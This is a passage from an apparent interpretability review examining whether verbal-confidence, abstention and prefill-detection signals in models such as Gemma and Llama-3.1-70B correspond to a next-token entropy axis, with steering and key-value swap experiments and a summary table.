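Kumaran added this direction in layers 31–40, one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt that asked for the decision. On 200 separate questions, steering towards low verbal confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high verbal confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. The part of $p$ at right angles to $r$ also changed abstention.

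This experiment avoids a weakness of the earlier steering. Its directions were built from activations on prompts with no option to abstain, so a preference for that option could not have shaped them directly. However, the published method describes no random-direction control, and the added vector was 12% as long as the residual stream, so some of the effect could be general disruption. Removing one direction related to the answer's probability may also leave other information about that probability in $r_\perp$.

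The causal evidence for separate signals comes only from Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, the two original directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer that best predicted abstention. Kumaran did not steer along the separated parts there, because they would have been hard to interpret.

### Detecting a prefilled answer

Models can also report on their own output without using the known entropy directions. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then judge whether the answer had been prefilled, meaning that someone else had written its beginning. They used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". If the model chooses a different food in response to the first prompt but the answer begins "Haggis is", the mismatch could reveal the prefill.

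A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values for one prompt with those from the paired prompt. After "Think of a food", for example, this could make the stored topic haggis even though the model had written about something else. In all eight subject areas, the replacement led the model to report a prefill that had not happened, at least when the researchers made it at a suitable point in the answer.

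The researchers also made the stored topic match a real prefill. This lowered the model's probability of reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 across the five areas they tested to below 0.01 in four and 0.16 in the fifth. The change worked even when they made it after the answer, just before the model began its analysis. This suggests that the model compares the intended topic with the answer only when it has to report on the answer.

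G. and Lindsey tested whether entropy or surprise carried this information by measuring how the new keys and values changed each layer's attention output. They split that change into a part along the entropy and surprise directions they had found earlier and a part at right angles to them. Adding only the part along those directions did not change the verdict, while adding the part at right angles reproduced the full effect.

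The information that changes the verdict therefore lies outside the known entropy and surprise directions. Those directions cover at most a few hundred of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so a random set of the same size would probably also miss most of the change. The experiment concerns a match between topics, not confidence in an answer, but it shows that a model's report about its output need not depend on signals that track its entropy.

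### Could these be the entropy axis?

| Signal | Model and position | Layers | Target | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy axis | Pythia-410M, value vectors of the final token | 12 and 23 (the last) in single-layer tests | Next-token entropy | No clear effect on calibration |
| Verbal confidence | Gemma 3 27B, line break after the answer | 21–26 | Confidence rating | Swaps move the rating towards the donor's |
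| Confidence when abstaining is an option | Gemma 3 27B, last token of the prompt | 30–40 | Abstention | Steering changes abstention from 66.5% to 7.0% |
| Commitment | Gemma 4 31B, found after the answer and steered at the later decision | 31–40 | Abstention | Low-confidence steering increases abstention |
| Intended topic | Llama-3.1-70B, tokens of the user's prompt | Stored keys and values across layers | Report of a prefill | Overwriting them reverses the report |

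None of the four studies examined how value vectors are arranged, so they can't directly confirm or rule out an entropy axis among those vectors. But the signals they found measure something different from predictive entropy. At the line break after an answer, predictive entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token of the prompt, while the confidence signal concerns the answer before it. At the final colon, a model could assign nearly all its probability to the rating "No chance", so that its entropy and its stated confidence would both be low.

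Abstention also has no simple relationship to entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and each of the other four options, including abstaining, 0.1. The entropy is 1.77 bits. If abstaining has the 0.6 instead, the entropy is the same but the model abstains. Changing entropy alone, as temperature does, leaves the most likely option the same, so it could not have changed Gemma's decisions. An earlier signal of uncertainty about the four answers could still influence the choice to abstain.

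Two of the experiments changed what later tokens receive from value vectors. One blocked attention from the colon to the line break, which removes the line break's value vector from each head's output at the colon. The other overwrote stored keys and values, which replaces the value vectors. But both interventions can also change the attention weights, and neither shows which direction in the value vectors matters.

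The line break may be a better place than the final token to look for value vectors that affect confidence, because many later tokens can attend to it. Researchers could find the direction in these value vectors that separates high from low confidence ratings, then swap only the component along that direction between answers, keeping the attention weights fixed. If each answer's rating shifted toward that of the answer it was swapped with, the value vectors would carry a confidence signal that the model uses. To test whether this direction is also an entropy axis, researchers could check whether it orders ordinary prompts by next-token entropy and whether shifting the value vectors along it changes that entropy.
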